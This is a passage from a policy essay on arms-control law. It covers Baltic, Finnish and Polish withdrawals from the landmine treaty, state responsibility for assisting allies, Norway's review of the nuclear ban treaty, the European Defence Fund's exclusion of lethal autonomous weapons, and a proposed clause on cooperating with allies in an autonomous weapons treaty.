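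In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty, and two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention, in March 2025.

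All five countries border Russia, and their governments cited the Russian threat as their reason for leaving the landmine treaty. They had joined it between 2003 and 2012, when an invasion seemed unlikely. By the time they left, they had become willing to accept more risk to civilians in order to slow an attack, though the mines were no safer than before.

The threat from Russia does not fully explain the recommendation, because Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay in the treaty. The four ministers made their recommendation three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine but only days after the United States paused its intelligence support to Kyiv, so fear of abandonment may have contributed. It cannot have been the only cause, because Lithuania's parliament had already voted in 2024 to leave the cluster munitions convention.

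The countries also had a legal reason to act early, because a government that expects to want a banned weapon in wartime has to withdraw before the war starts. Under both treaties, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war at that point, it must wait until the war ends. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave the landmine treaty, so it declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead.

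These withdrawals have created a new problem for allies that remain in the landmine treaty, such as Germany, which is stationing a brigade in Lithuania. German soldiers may not lay mines, but in a war they might have to defend a position behind a Lithuanian minefield. By the stricter governments' test, they would be taking direct military advantage of it. Under the British and Canadian declarations, their presence alone would not count as assistance.

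### When helping an ally is unlawful

A state can be responsible for helping an ally act unlawfully even if no weapons treaty applies. Under a general rule that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state that assists another's unlawful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if the helper did it. Lawyers disagree about whether the helper must also intend to make the act easier. Britain withheld intelligence about boats in the Caribbean because of a similar concern.

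The general rule does not make the Dutch responsible for an American cluster strike that is lawful for the United States, because there is no unlawful act to assist. Only the cluster munitions convention's ban on assistance could apply to a Dutch crew that refuelled the bomber. If the American pilot deliberately bombed a market full of civilians, the strike would violate the law of war, which binds both countries. Article 21 of the convention would not be a defence, because it covers only cooperation "in accordance with international law".

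Without a treaty on autonomous weapons, a Belgian radar crew does not break the law merely because the American launcher it supports fires without human approval. Belgium could be responsible if the launcher's attacks were unlawful and it knew enough about them. One mistaken shot at a helicopter might not meet that test, because an accident is not always a violation. If Belgium kept supplying data after several such accidents, it would find it harder to claim it did not know. A treaty that banned the launcher's automatic mode and forbade assisting its use could make Belgium responsible for every track it supplied, including those of real attackers.

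### The nuclear ban treaty and Norway's review

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the United Nations adopted in 2017, bans possessing, using and threatening to use the weapons. It also bans hosting them and helping or encouraging anyone to do what it prohibits, and it allows no reservations. It has no clause like Article 21, and no NATO member has joined it. The Netherlands was the only member to take part in the negotiations, and it voted against the text.

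In February 2018, the Norwegian parliament asked the government to examine what joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would mean. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Review of the consequences for Norway of ratifying the Treaty* (2018) found no legal conflict with the North Atlantic Treaty, which does not mention nuclear weapons, but it did find a political one. Norway had endorsed NATO's strategy and summit declarations, which describe nuclear weapons as a core part of deterrence, and could not also ban them without "fundamentally challenging the unity of the Alliance".

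The ministry found that Norway would have to leave the Nuclear Planning Group and would lose influence over NATO's nuclear policy. It also found that Norway's refusal to host nuclear weapons in peacetime would become a legal obligation that extended to wartime. That would remove the uncertainty Holst had valued, which a Nordic nuclear-weapon-free zone might also have removed.

Nystuen, Egeland and Hugo (2018), in *The TPNW and its implications for Norway*, agreed that membership of both treaties was legally possible but were less worried about the politics. They wrote for the Norwegian Academy of International Law, with support from a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. They thought Norway would have to stop encouraging its allies to keep nuclear weapons, which it could do by blocking NATO texts that referred favourably to the weapons' possible use or by adding footnotes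 to those texts. They thought the allies would do best to play down Norway's decision. They suggested that punishment was less likely if several allies joined the TPNW together, moved slowly and interpreted the rules on transit narrowly.

The ministry replied that the dissenters who used footnotes in the 1980s had significantly weakened their own influence and undermined NATO's unity. Schlüter's account of avoiding a footnote supports the claim about influence, but Denmark's experience gives little support to the claim about unity.

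A clause like Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions would probably not have brought NATO members into the nuclear ban treaty. Allies can plan a whole campaign without cluster munitions, and a party to the convention can leave their use to others. NATO's nuclear policy, however, is a joint activity in which members threaten to use nuclear weapons on one another's behalf. A clause that let a party keep endorsing that threat would cancel the treaty's ban on encouraging it. Negotiators of an autonomous weapons treaty would face the same difficulty only if autonomous attack became as central to NATO's plans as nuclear deterrence is.

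### The European Defence Fund's condition

Governments can also limit how shared money is used instead of limiting their own arsenals. The European Defence Fund pays companies and research bodies to develop military technology together, with a budget of about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its projects normally need participants from at least three countries. Norway, which is outside the EU, can also take part.

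Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) denies European Defence Fund money to projects developing "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement ...". Projects developing "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes" can still receive funding. The article also excludes any weapon that international law already prohibits.

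Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, traces how this wording came about. The European Commission's proposal mentioned autonomous weapons only in its preamble. The European Parliament then proposed excluding weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". Unlike the Parliament's version, the final text requires only the *possibility* of control, covers only strikes against people, and makes the exception for defence.

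Each change makes more weapons eligible. A drone that can attack people without approval remains eligible if its operator could have controlled the choice of target, because the Fund pays for development and does not decide how armies use the result. A drone that hunts empty vehicles is eligible without any human control. For a drone that hunts crewed tanks, officials would have to decide whether a strike on a tank is a strike against humans. The interceptors in the earlier examples are clearly eligible because they are defensive and shoot at machines. The clause would exclude a drone that searches a town for armed men and attacks them with no way for anyone to intervene. The regulation does not define meaningful human control, so officials and their advisers have to decide the cases in between.

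All 27 EU governments voted for the regulation, including several that, according to Turek, had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks. Those governments could accept the term here because the regulation limits only what the EU pays for. A French company can develop an excluded weapon with French money, and the regulation leaves each government in charge of its own arms exports. An Austrian minister can still tell parliament that Austria's contribution to the Fund will not pay for such a weapon.

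This arrangement avoids part of Denmark's problem with the 48 million kroner, because the EU's condition applies to the whole project and nobody has to trace one member's money. But the condition doesn't cover everything that engineers learn from the project, so a company could still develop navigation or target-recognition software with a European grant and then use it in an excluded weapon that its own government pays for.

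Enforcement begins with an ethics self-assessment, in which applicants must explain which functions of a weapon will be autonomous. The Commission screens the proposals with independent experts, examines the serious cases in more depth, and must reject any that it finds ethically unacceptable. ENAAT (2025), a network that campaigns against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise" and criticises the secrecy around the checks. Turek, who welcomes the clause, asks EU officials to explain how they apply the test in practice. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing whether the clause has stopped any project or only discouraged companies from proposing one.

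This was still more than the Parliament had achieved in May 2018, when it gave up its attempt to bar controversial new weapons from a €500 million forerunner of the Fund, as Teffer reports in *'Killer robot' projects eligible for EU defence fund*.

The exclusion may not last. The Fund ends in 2027, and the Council of the EU's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026), the member governments' position on its successor, would repeal the 2021 regulation. The exclusion will survive only if the new law repeats it. For AGILE, a planned programme to get new technology to soldiers within one to three years, Agence Europe reports that the governments want to exclude lethal autonomous systems that operate outside a responsible human chain of command or cannot be used lawfully. This wording is close to the French formula and would be easier to satisfy than the Fund's, because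 a commander can be responsible for a weapon without controlling whom it attacks.

### A clause for autonomous weapons

The UN's expert group is to draft an instrument by the end of 2028. If it becomes a binding protocol, Belgium would probably join and the United States would probably not. A clause modelled on Article 21 might contain four rules.

1. A party may take part in operations with a non-party that uses banned autonomous weapons.
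2. A party may not itself acquire or activate such a weapon, choose the types of target it searches for, or ask an ally to switch it to a banned mode.
3. Before an operation, a party must declare whether its sensors may guide such a weapon.
4. A party must ask its allies not to use the banned modes, and must report any joint operation in which they did.

The third rule has no counterpart in the cluster munitions convention. Once American soldiers have loaded a cluster shell, they can fire it without Dutch help, but an American interceptor may depend on a Belgian radar until the moment it hits. If the treaty did not mention data, some governments would call the radar feed military cooperation and others would call it assistance, and the dispute could last as long as the one over Article 21.

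The second rule would also need care. A Belgian commander facing a drone attack would ask the Americans for air defence without specifying a mode, perhaps knowing that the launcher was set to fire by itself. This request would be legal under the "exclusive control" test. A stricter test could depend on whether the commander knew that only a banned mode could meet the request.

Supporters of such a clause can argue that it keeps allies in the treaty. Finabel considers Article 21 necessary to NATO's existence, which is probably too strong, because the allies managed the landmine ban without such a clause. Still, many NATO members accepted the cluster munitions ban, while none accepted the nuclear ban, which has no such clause. The comparison is uneven because nuclear weapons matter far more to NATO's strategy. Membership also had effects at home, since the parties to the cluster munitions convention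 had destroyed all their declared stocks by the end of 2023 and later ministers could not simply order replacements.

Critics reply that the exception can weaken the norm as well as protect soldiers. Human Rights Watch (2021) describes how a few parties cited Article 21(3) when they opposed a declaration condemning all use of cluster munitions. But Article 21 also obliges the parties to discourage use, so these governments were using one paragraph to avoid the duty in another. The German depot gives critics a second example, in which a country that had banned a weapon remained part of its supply chain.

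The danger would be greater with autonomous weapons. A country could give up its own launchers, connect its radars to an ally's, and be protected by a weapon it had promised to ban. Its radar might contribute more to each shot than the country ever contributed to a cluster strike. If a clause allowed this without limit, the ban would have little effect inside a shared air defence network. Forbidding it entirely could force Belgium to choose between the treaty and the network, and Washington would then have an argument against letting other allies join. Rule 3 would let each party make that choice publicly, and the reports under rule 4 would show the others what it had chosen.

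A clause on working with allies would not keep a country in a treaty if it wanted the banned weapon for itself. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention even though Article 21 allowed it to fight beside American forces that used such weapons. The states nearest Russia would probably leave, or never join, a treaty that banned automatic interceptors. A treaty that followed the European Defence Fund in restricting mainly weapons that attack people would limit those states less, and Belgium would have to worry less often about where its radar data went.
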